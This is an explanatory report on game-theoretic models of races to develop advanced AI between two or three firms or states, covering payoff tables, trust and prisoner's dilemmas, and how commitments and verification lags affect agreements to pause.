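# Commitments, staged agreements and verification in two- and three-player AI race games

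## The AI race as a game with two and three players

An AI race game is a mathematical model in which competing companies or states each choose how fast to develop artificial intelligence. Getting ahead brings profit, influence or military power, but going fast raises the chance of a catastrophe, usually a loss of human control over very capable systems, that would harm cautious and reckless players alike. Researchers in economics, political science and philosophy use these models to work out when rivals will race even though all of them would do better by holding back, and whether an agreement could prevent this. An agreement here means any joint arrangement on restraint. It may include commitments that a party cannot easily undo, stages completed in sequence, and verification, which means checking that each party does what it promised.

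In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that leaders of rival firms soon voiced support. But even a firm that supports a slowdown in principle may think a rival will press ahead while it waits, and governments can think the same about each other.

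### Moves, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player, counting everything the player cares about. In the simplest race game, each player can either advance (continue capability development) or pause (stop it). A move is dominant if it gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the other players do.

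Many games have no dominant moves, and the usual tool for analysing them is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves from which no player can gain by changing only its own move. An equilibrium can be bad for every player, and a game can have more than one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would both rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the theory does not predict which one they will pick.

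The debate about AI races is largely about two simple games, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by advancing whatever the other does, though both would rather both pause than both advance. In a trust dilemma, each player prefers to pause if the other pauses and to advance if the other advances. A trust dilemma therefore has a good equilibrium in which both pause and a bad one in which both advance, and players who expect restraint from each other can stay in the good one. A promise alone is much less effective in a prisoner's dilemma, because each player gains by breaking it. Race games are also normally noncooperative, which means that the players have no way to make an agreement binding, as the encyclopedia article *Game Theory* explains.

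### Racing to the Precipice

Formal work on AI races goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. A journal version appeared in *AI and Society* in 2016. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely, and then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for all.

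A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0 to 1. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The incentive to cut safety is easiest to see when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain and loss are equal, at *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. More rivals lower the safety level because each team is less likely to win and face the added risk from its own cuts, while the benefit of a small edge stays the same.

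Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case in which each team knows only its own capability and the case in which every team knows every team's capability. With enmity at 1 and µ at 2, their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster (my calculation).

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 33% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 50% |
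| All capabilities | 42% | 53% |

Risk is higher with three teams than with two in every row of the table, and it rises with each row down. The effect of knowledge surprised the authors. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

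Neither pattern always holds. When capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams makes the race safer because the winner is less likely to be a weak team. At µ = 6, the risk falls from 3.7 percent with two teams to 3.1 percent with three (own arithmetic).

The result on information depends heavily on the rule that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise the model by adding luck. A parameter called decisiveness sets how reliably a small lead turns into victory. They find that, unless decisiveness is high, public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. This matters for agreements because inspectors who check on restraint are likely to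 reveal something about capability too. These two models suggest that such disclosure is a serious worry only if small leads decide the AI race.

More recent models mostly reach the same conclusion as the 2013 report about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each laboratory races harder when there are more of them, provided that total danger at a given research effort does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed danger of its own, individual effort can fall as laboratories join, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

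The Armstrong model cannot represent an agreement that unfolds over time. All teams choose a safety level once, simultaneously, and then the race ends. No team can watch another and react, or slow down a little first and more later. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts made this criticism in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019) and added that the model has no rewards or penalties for safe conduct. Armstrong and colleagues had mentioned a dynamic version as a possible refinement but did not develop it.

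### The two-player table

A simpler table makes a better base for adding the parts of an agreement. The one below comes from Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a paper by an economist at Texas A&M University on pause agreements between two countries. Each country attaches a value of 1 to surviving, apart from any question of power, and a further value of 4 to strategic control. If both pause or both advance, they share control equally. A lone advancer takes all of it. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent when neither advances, 20 percent when one does and 40 percent when both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Catastrophe wipes out both survival and control, and the costs are gone in any case, so that

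payoff = (1 − risk) × (1 + share of control × 4) − cost.

The four cases work out as follows:

- Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 each.
- Both advance: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 each.
- A lone advancer: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.
- The country that pauses while its rival advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

In the table, country A's payoff stands first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
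| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If B pauses, A gets 2.5 by pausing and 3.2 by advancing. If B advances, A gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing. Advancing is therefore dominant for A and, by symmetry, for B. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, whose only equilibrium is a race that leaves each country with 1.0 when both could have had 2.5. The 1.5 that each forgoes consists of 0.9 from lower catastrophe risk and 0.6 from saved development costs. It is also the most that either would give up for an agreement that worked, so Gan can use it as a ceiling on what the two countries will pay for monitoring.

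The numbers are illustrative. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and control and does not calibrate them, and the risks and costs are also chosen inputs. A different risk could overturn the result. If one country advancing alone brought a risk of 35 percent instead of 20, that country would get 2.45, slightly less than the 2.5 from joint restraint, while the country left behind would get 0.45 (own arithmetic). Each would then pause if the other paused and advance if the other advanced, which is a trust dilemma. The result changes because a country that advances alone now runs nearly the full risk of a race.

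The best choice also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. In Gan's formula, a catastrophe leaves a country with nothing, apart from the costs it has already incurred. If it instead meant a further loss of 8, pausing would be dominant, because a country would get 1.7 from pausing and 1.6 from advancing if its rival paused, and −1.0 from pausing and −2.2 from advancing if its rival raced (own arithmetic). Roussel and colleagues build their model around this variable, allowing the harm from an uncontrolled system to exceed the value of winning safely. They find that a mutual pause is stable if the harm is great enough. At intermediate levels of harm, the result is either a trust dilemma or an outcome in which the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, depending on how far apart the rivals are. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but *Racing to Ruin* (2026) supports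 the general point. In its model of competing firms, when disaster risk is high relative to profits, firms prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop.

Whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma thus depends partly on what governments and companies believe about the danger. Gan's table is the harder case for an agreement, and a sensible test, because terms that hold even when both sides are tempted to cheat require less trust between them.

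### Threats that a player would carry out

Agreements often rest on threats, such as a threat to advance if the other player does. A table of simultaneous moves cannot show whether a player would carry out such a threat, because nobody moves second. When moves have an order, game theorists use a stricter concept than Nash equilibrium, called subgame-perfect equilibrium. A subgame is the rest of the game after some point in it. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players' plans form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches, which rules out empty threats.

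Backward induction is the method for finding such an equilibrium in games where players see all earlier moves. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, define it as working out the best choice at the last moves, then taking those choices as given and going back a step at a time.

A more dangerous race can weaken the threat that was supposed to prevent it. Suppose the same two countries have agreed to pause, and A has announced that it will resume development if it catches B advancing. If A does catch B, resuming gives A the race payoff of 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6, so A will resume, and B can foresee this. If a two-sided race carried a risk of 60 percent instead of 40, resuming would give A only 0.4. A would then rather wait, and B could advance without fearing that A would resume (own arithmetic).

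### The three-player table

Gan's game has two countries. Applying the same formula to three identical countries requires two more assumptions. First, the risk of catastrophe is 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent when zero, one, two or three countries advance, so a race among all three is as dangerous as a race between the two in Gan's game. Second, the countries that advance share control equally, or all three do if none advances. All figures in this table are this report's own calculations.

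| Other players advancing | Payoff from pausing | Payoff from advancing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| One | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.6 |

If all three pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 4/3) − 0.2 = 1.9. If all advance, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 4/3) − 0.8 = 0.6. If only one advances, it still gets 3.2 and the other two get 0.6 each. If two advance, each gets 0.7 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.3, and the one that pauses gets 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

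Advancing gives more in every row, so it is dominant again and all three race. An agreement is harder to sustain than with two players. Joint restraint now gives each party 1.3 more than the race, down from 1.5, because each holds a third of the control instead of half. The gain from advancing alone has risen from 0.7 to 1.3, since a lone advancer still takes everything. The game is also further from a trust dilemma, because a lone advance would have to carry a risk above 46 percent before it gave less than joint restraint, and that threshold is higher than the risk when all three race.

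The last row is the most fragile, with a margin of only 0.1. Suppose the third racer added to Gan's original risks, so that the risk was 40 percent with two players advancing and 50 percent with three. A player whose two rivals both advanced would then get 0.40 by pausing and 0.37 by advancing. Advancing would no longer be dominant, and in equilibrium two players would advance while the third paused. So the three-player dilemma depends more on the exact risks than the two-player one does, even without considering two-player coalitions.

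### What the tables omit

The largest omission from the tables is time. Each player chooses once, while real developers can speed up, stop and start again. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can do this at any moment, while a safety threshold rises steadily and danger grows with how far the more capable firm has exceeded it. When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, both racing and a paced advance are equilibria, and at high levels racing is no longer one. Changing the risks in Gan's table produces a similar sequence, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model restraint can also depend on what the firms expect each other to do next. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them.

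Both tables also treat the players as equals. Gan's fuller model instead places the follower six months behind the leader, and its calibration implies that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. The leader's advances therefore help the follower advance too. Computing power also keeps growing during a pause, so a secret advance succeeds faster if it starts late in the pause. Unequal players may also want different things. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of when states deploy risky technologies, finds that a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

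Roussel and colleagues defend modelling the race as a game between two states because few places have the computing infrastructure and talent. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also takes the United States and China as the two primary actors. But Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races at once, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A government that promises to pause is promising on behalf of firms that compete with one another, but a two-state payoff table treats them all as one player making one decision.

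## Working out what an agreement has to fix

Small changes to Gan's numbers turned his prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma or made pausing dominant, and what an agreement has to fix depends on which game the players are in. If pausing is dominant, they need no agreement. In a trust dilemma they need assurance, which means good grounds for expecting each other to pause. Assurance is not enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because a country certain its rival will pause still gains 0.7 by advancing. It will pause only if something changes its payoffs, such as a penalty or a commitment it cannot escape.

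Real rivals also act over time and often learn about each other late. Two firms that would hold back if each could see what the other was doing may race because they lack timely information. In other races, the players prefer racing to joint restraint and will not want an agreement.

### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the United States and China face a trust dilemma over superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Their paper, a preprint, accepts for the sake of argument two assumptions behind calls for an American crash programme. One is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. The other is that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman then argue that the same assumptions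 make racing dangerous for the state that does it, for three reasons:

- A rival that expects to be at the winner's mercy has reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds, even at the risk of war.
- A system able to defeat a superpower's military could also destroy the state that built it. The sudden leap in capability that a decisive advantage requires also leaves little time to develop controls.
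- Whoever controlled the system at home would hold power that courts and legislatures could hardly check.

In Gan's terms, war and loss of control make advancing alone riskier, the change that turned his payoff table into a trust dilemma. The domestic danger gives weaker support for that reading, since leaders who expect to hold that power may not count it as a loss.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the game with payoffs of 10 each if both states cooperate and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the chance that the other will cooperate is above one in nine, about 11 percent (own arithmetic). This fits their conclusion that verification could be far from perfect and still work. But they chose the payoffs to show a trust dilemma and did not estimate them.

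Other trust dilemmas require much more confidence that the rival will pause. In Gan's table with a 35 percent risk for a lone advance, pausing is worth 2.5*q* + 0.45(1 − *q*) and advancing is worth 2.45*q* + 1.0(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is better only if *q* is above 92 percent. Even if a lone advance carried the full 40 percent risk of a two-sided race, the threshold would be 67 percent (own arithmetic).

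Katzke and Futerman write that the confidence a country needs in its rival's restraint falls as the gap between the good equilibrium and the bad one widens. That is true if joint restraint becomes more valuable and nothing else changes. In Gan's variant, joint restraint is worth two and a half times as much as the race, but a country still needs near certainty because it gains only 0.05 by pausing when its rival pauses and loses 0.55 by pausing when its rival advances. So showing that a race is a trust dilemma does not show that weak verification is enough.

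One of their own examples is also far from the 11 percent. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China builds one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which it considers equally bad. Racing is then the smaller risk. The United States would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would not build the system (own arithmetic). The example leaves out the danger of war, and including it would lower the confidence required.

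The paper distinguishes two ways to provide assurance. A commitment changes a player's payoffs, while verification changes only what the other player believes. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to survival, so they rely mainly on verification. This is reasonable in a trust dilemma, where a state that sees its rival complying has no motive to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, the state has a motive to cheat even then, so verification helps only if a detected breach has consequences.

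### The reward for winning and the shared cost

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), at the American research organisation RAND, derive the dividing line between the two games in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects precautions. Exactly one country is first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military importance. The winner receives *A* and the other country receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger of misuse, loss of control or conflict.

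Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from one half to 1 − *x*. The expected gain is therefore (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), against a loss of *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.2, so the gain is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. A shared cost of 1 makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and a shared cost of 2.5 makes it a trust dilemma. In the trust dilemma, the confidence each country needs in the other's restraint equals the gain divided by the cost, which is 72 percent at a cost of 2.5 and 36 percent at a cost of 5 (own arithmetic).

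Pausing is never dominant in this game, however large the harm from accelerating. The game makes the strong assumption that all of the harm occurs as soon as one country accelerates, so a country whose rival has already done so can only gain by following. In Gan's table, by contrast, the second country to advance raises the risk from 20 to 40 percent.

A second version of the model adds time. The countries play round after round, AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability *p*, and in the meantime both earn returns from ordinary AI progress. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, mutual restraint is stable when the interim return from it exceeds the interim return from accelerating alone by more than

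((1 − *p*) / *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*].

With a gain of 1.8 and a cost of 1, the necessary margin is 0.09 per round if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and 0.8 if the chance is 50 percent (own arithmetic). An agreement signed while AGI looks distant could therefore fail as it comes closer, even if nobody's view of the danger changes. The model does not guarantee that restraint earns more before AGI arrives, and if it doesn't, countries cannot escape the prisoner's dilemma this way. Countries can also threaten to accelerate in later rounds, but as Abraham and colleagues point out, a punishment works only if the rival can detect the offence.

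### When one side is ahead

Both models treat the countries as equals. Roussel and colleagues instead let one country lead, and map the stable outcomes for leads of different sizes. In their model, a country that races has a safety level *s* of 0.85, which means a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. A country that pauses has a safety level of 1 but moves more slowly. The 15 percent is a judgement based on expert surveys. In the largest survey, which covered over 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave catastrophic outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

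Four quantities decide which outcomes are stable:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. At 1, a state that safely loses gets nothing.
- The cost of lost control, *C*, counts the harm in multiples of the value of a safe win.
- Uncertainty, σ, sets how much luck there is in the race. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability *P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

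The frontrunner has two thresholds. It pauses beside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × (1 − *P*) − 1,

where *B* is (1 − *s*)/σ, the boost from racing. It pauses even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ [*sW* / (1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

The laggard's thresholds have *P* in place of 1 − *P*. They are higher because the laggard has more to gain from a gamble. The table applies these formulas with a winner's advantage of 1 and uncertainty of 0.1 (own arithmetic). Each cell gives the values of *C* that lead to its column's outcome.

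| Frontrunner's lead | Both race | Trust dilemma | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

Equal rivals are in a trust dilemma across a wide range of levels of fear of catastrophe, so assuring each that the other will pause could help them a lot. A lead of 0.1 shrinks that range from both ends, because the laggard needs a stronger fear before it will pause beside a pausing frontrunner, while the frontrunner becomes readier to pause alone. A lead of 0.2 is larger than the 0.15 that a state gains by cutting precautions, so the frontrunner can pause and stay ahead while the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. An agreement would then have to change the laggard's payoff rather than build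 trust, because the frontrunner is already pausing and the laggard would race even if it were sure of that.

Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to race peaks when states are level. That is true of the range of costs at which a race is possible, which extends up to 8.9 when states are level. But the range at which a race is the only stable outcome is widest when one state leads by about 0.13 (own calculation). Two slightly unequal states may therefore need enforcement at a level of danger where two equal states would need only assurance.

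Lower stakes and more luck both reduce the incentive to race. At parity, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 moves the limits of the trust dilemma from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty, σ, while keeping the advantage at 1 moves them to 0.8 and 2.2 (own arithmetic). In the formulas one side always wins, and σ only governs how reliably a lead turns into victory, although the paper describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. The result for σ therefore supports the narrower claim that states have less reason to race when a small lead is unlikely to decide the outcome.

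Whether the frontrunner would accept a pause also depends on what the pause involves. In this model, when both states pause, one of them still ends up with a safe superintelligence, and it is more likely to be the frontrunner. A moratorium therefore takes away little of the frontrunner's lead. The frontrunner would be less willing to accept a moratorium that froze development for years while the laggard caught up.

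Roussel and colleagues believe that conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, because the perceived danger is rising. They cite open letters, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. This evidence shows public and official concern, but not how a government would weigh loss of control against strategic advantage. Roussel and colleagues' thresholds depend on that comparison.

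### If winning is not decisive

All of these models attach a large reward to coming first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the assumption that the winner gains a decisive advantage, and Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their challenges are important. If the challenges are right, the gain from accelerating shrinks in the RAND model and every threshold falls in Roussel and colleagues' model.

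The effect is large in Gan's table, where a lone advancer takes all strategic control. If it took only three quarters, it would get 0.8 × (1 + 3) − 0.8 = 2.4, less than the 2.5 from joint restraint. The country left behind would get 0.8 × (1 + 1) − 0.2 = 1.4, more than the 1.0 from joining the race. Pausing would be dominant, so the countries would need no agreement. If the lone advancer's share were between about 78 and 87 percent, each country would want to advance if the other paused and pause if the other advanced, so one would end up advancing while the other paused (own arithmetic).

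Katzke and Futerman think the objection weakens both the case for racing and the case against it. Without a decisive advantage there is less reason to race, but a rival also has less reason to attack the leading project, and a system that escaped control would be less certain to overwhelm its makers. They acknowledge that their argument depends on assuming a decisive advantage. It is a reply to people who want to race for that advantage, and it leaves open what states should do if the advantage is smaller.

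### Firms that can stop only once

In *Racing to Ruin*, a preprint from July 2026, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that watch each other's progress. Each firm advances its technology at a constant speed until it stops, and it can never restart. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster that would end all profits arrives at a rate set by the more advanced firm. Only advancing the technology creates this risk, so once both firms have stopped, they keep their profits safely.

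Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh find a ceiling that the technology never passes in any equilibrium. If two firms are at the same level and one stops, the other weighs the proportional rise in its profit from going slightly further against the disaster rate. The ceiling is the level at which the disaster rate catches up with that rise. Beyond it, a firm whose rival has stopped wants to stop as well. A firm that stops at the ceiling can therefore count on its rival to notice and follow, so neither has a reason to continue.

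There is also a floor, the level at which a firm would stop if its rival never advanced. The distance between floor and ceiling depends on how firms earn money. In one example, technology cuts the costs of two firms selling in the same market, and the floor is 0.51 and the ceiling 0.59. In another, the firms share a prize according to their relative technology, which makes being ahead more valuable. With one set of the paper's parameters, the floor is then about 1.9 and the ceiling about 3.5 (own arithmetic).

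Even with full visibility, the firms go further than is best for them. Each ignores the harm that its own progress does to the other, so both would gain by stopping together slightly before the ceiling. Neither would keep a promise to do so, because a firm whose rival stops before the ceiling does better by going on alone. An earlier cap therefore needs enforcement even when neither firm can hide anything.

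Now suppose that firms learn of a rival's stop only after a random delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, disaster risk is high enough that firms would stop at once if they could see each other perfectly. Per unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.74 (the last two figures are this report's calculations). Racing forever is still an equilibrium if the average delay exceeds 15 units of time, because a firm that stops loses ground to its rival and remains exposed to disaster until the news arrives.

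With shorter delays, the firms in this example eventually stop in every equilibrium. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, so the technology can overshoot the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under a condition on profits and risk, the expected overshoot shrinks to zero as the detection delay does.

### Why faster detection can hurt

The same paper then extends the model so that neither firm knows whether its rival is rational or a type that never stops. Trust in this model means the probability that the rival is rational. Rational firms can all stop on a known date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows when it finds out. Stopping first usually requires more trust.

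The result is three zones of trust. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because if one firm stops, the other is too likely to keep racing. With medium trust, rational firms have equilibria in which they stop together and others in which they race forever. With high trust, stopping first is worthwhile whenever the rival seems too likely to hold out. This limits how often two rational firms can race forever, and the limit falls with the square of the odds.

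When firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes more attractive, because the rival will follow sooner. But a firm also loses less by ignoring a common stopping date and racing on until it has proof that the other firm has stopped, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops.

In the paper's example, suppose the odds that the rival is rational are 0.09, or a probability of about 8 percent. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, stopping together is an equilibrium. If it takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay is below 0.56. Against a rational rival that has stopped, waiting for proof is worth 5.1 at a delay of 2.3 and 7.9 at a delay of 0.56, compared with 10 for stopping together (delays and values calculated for this report from the paper's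 rates and formulas). A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore end restraint, even where a large improvement would have secured it.

The chance of a rational rival is so low in this example because the firms have little to lose. Racing forever is worth only 1.18, so even a small chance of getting 10 justifies stopping. The numbers are not a guide to real firms, but the mechanism matters for any agreement in which each party waits for the other to go first.

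These results assume that firms cannot restart once they stop, and that the danger ends when they do. If firms could restart, the ceiling would no longer hold, and threats to resume could support either a longer race or an earlier stop. If the danger persisted after firms stopped, the growth of the risk, rather than its level, would restrain them. A severe but constant background risk could prolong the race, because firms that already expect disaster have little future profit to protect.

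### Firms that can slow down and resume

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a preprint from September 2026, drops both assumptions. Fudenberg and Koh measure each firm's speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and pausing development there does not remove the risk. Firms can avoid the danger by pacing, which means advancing exactly as fast as safety does.

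A firm's profit grows at rate *a* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *b* with its rival's, where *a* is larger than *b*. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*. Take the simplest case, in which the disaster rate is a constant *h* whenever technology is ahead of safety. For two firms that start level at the threshold, pacing forever is worth 1 / (*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)) per unit of current profit. Racing forever is worth 1 / (*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*). Pacing is worth at least as much when

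*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

This is the lower of two cutoffs. Below it, the firms prefer a race, and pacing cannot last because either firm can guarantee itself the racing payoff by racing. But the firms count only their own lost profits, and a disaster might also harm people who have no say in the decision.

The upper cutoff depends on what a firm would do if its rival always raced. Giving up one unit of capability costs it *a* in the logarithm of profit, and saves it at most *h* / (1 − *g*) in accumulated disaster risk. Racing therefore remains the best reply as long as

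*h* ≤ (1 − *g*)*a*.

Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so both firms racing without ever slowing down is no longer an equilibrium. The same cutoffs apply when danger rises with distance from the threshold. In that case, Fudenberg and Koh use an effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would give an endless race the same value as it has under the rising danger.

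Let *a* = 2, *b* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5. The cutoffs are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. Pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.40. Racing is worth 0.43 at a hazard of 0.3, 0.37 at 0.7 and 0.34 at 0.9 (own arithmetic). At a hazard of 0.7 or 0.9, both firms would rather that both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh use the same values, with an effective hazard of 0.9, in a case where one firm starts slightly ahead and its rival always races. The leader gets 0.3448 by racing immediately and 0.3396 by waiting for the rival to catch up and then racing.

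The middle region thus resembles a trust dilemma. When one player leads, the pacing equilibrium also requires it to hold back until the follower has caught up. If technology is already far ahead of safety, the leader would lose too much growth and face too much risk of disaster by waiting, so it keeps racing. Pacing is therefore easier to start before technology gets far ahead of safety.

Safety research can change the type of game without any agreement. If safety progress speeds up from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.45, the firms would move from a game in which only racing lasts to one in which an endless race is no longer an equilibrium (own arithmetic). Faster safety progress makes racing less attractive because a firm that paces gives up less growth. But a race can survive even when safety advances almost as fast as technology, if danger starts from zero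 and rises steadily with distance from the threshold.

### How late a rival can find out

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that firms see each other's models only after a fixed lag *L*, when the models go on the market. Both firms start by pacing. If one secretly switches to full speed, it gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival can notice and do the same. Both then move at full speed, so the lead remains until a disaster occurs.

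With a constant hazard, the value of this deviation is the sum of two parts:

*B*(*L*) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(*r* − *a* + *bg* + *h*)*t*) d*t* + e^(*b*(1 − *g*)*L*) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(*r* − *a* + *b* + *h*)*t*) d*t*.

The first part of *B*(*L*) is the profit earned while the rival is still pacing. The second is the profit earned once both are racing, which the lead increases. Pacing holds as long as *B*(*L*) does not exceed the value of pacing, so the longest workable lag is the one at which the two are equal.

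For the numbers above, the equation reduces to

1/(1.5 + *h*) − e^(−(1.5 + *h*)*L*) × [1/(1.5 + *h*) − 1/(2 + *h*)] = 0.40.

At a hazard of 0.7, the exponential must equal 0.648, which gives a longest tolerable lag of about 0.20 units of time. At 0.9 it must equal 0.232, and the longest tolerable lag is about 0.61, so a lag of 0.5 is short enough only at the higher hazard. At the lower cutoff of 0.5 no lag is tolerable, and from 1.0 upwards pacing can be sustained with any lag (own arithmetic). The time units do not correspond to months or years, because nobody has fitted the model to data.

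The tolerable lag is much longer when the danger is greater, because a secret lead is worth less when disaster may soon end all profits. Monitoring therefore has to be quickest when firms see just enough danger to prefer pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as METR, which tests advanced AI models, follow internal development before deployment. Their model leaves out the cost of monitoring.

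Quicker information always helps in the September model but can hurt in *Racing to Ruin*, partly because the monitors report different things. In *Racing to Ruin* they report that a rival has stopped, and a firm that doubts its rival may put off its own stop until the report arrives. In the September model they report what a rival has built, so they can expose a breach of restraint that is already under way, and no firm doubts that its rival is rational. When mistrust is deep, an agreement therefore needs more than each side's promise to stop once it has confirmed that the other has stopped. A fixed stopping date with a penalty for missing it would reduce the advantage of waiting.

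### Matching the remedy to the race

Players who mistake a trust dilemma for a prisoner's dilemma may set up penalties and inspections they did not need, or give up on an agreement that would have held. A country that makes the opposite mistake in Gan's prisoner's dilemma may pause while its rival advances and get a payoff of 0.6 instead of 2.5. The players may also disagree about which game they are in. Abraham and colleagues exclude this possibility by giving both countries the same view of the risks and rewards.

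| Type of race | How to recognise it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing is dominant | Each player pauses whatever its rival does | Nothing |
| Trust dilemma | Each pauses if confident enough that its rival will | Mutual assurance, with the necessary confidence worked out from the payoffs |
| Restraint undermined by delay | Each would hold back if it could see a rival's advance in time | Earlier information about advances |
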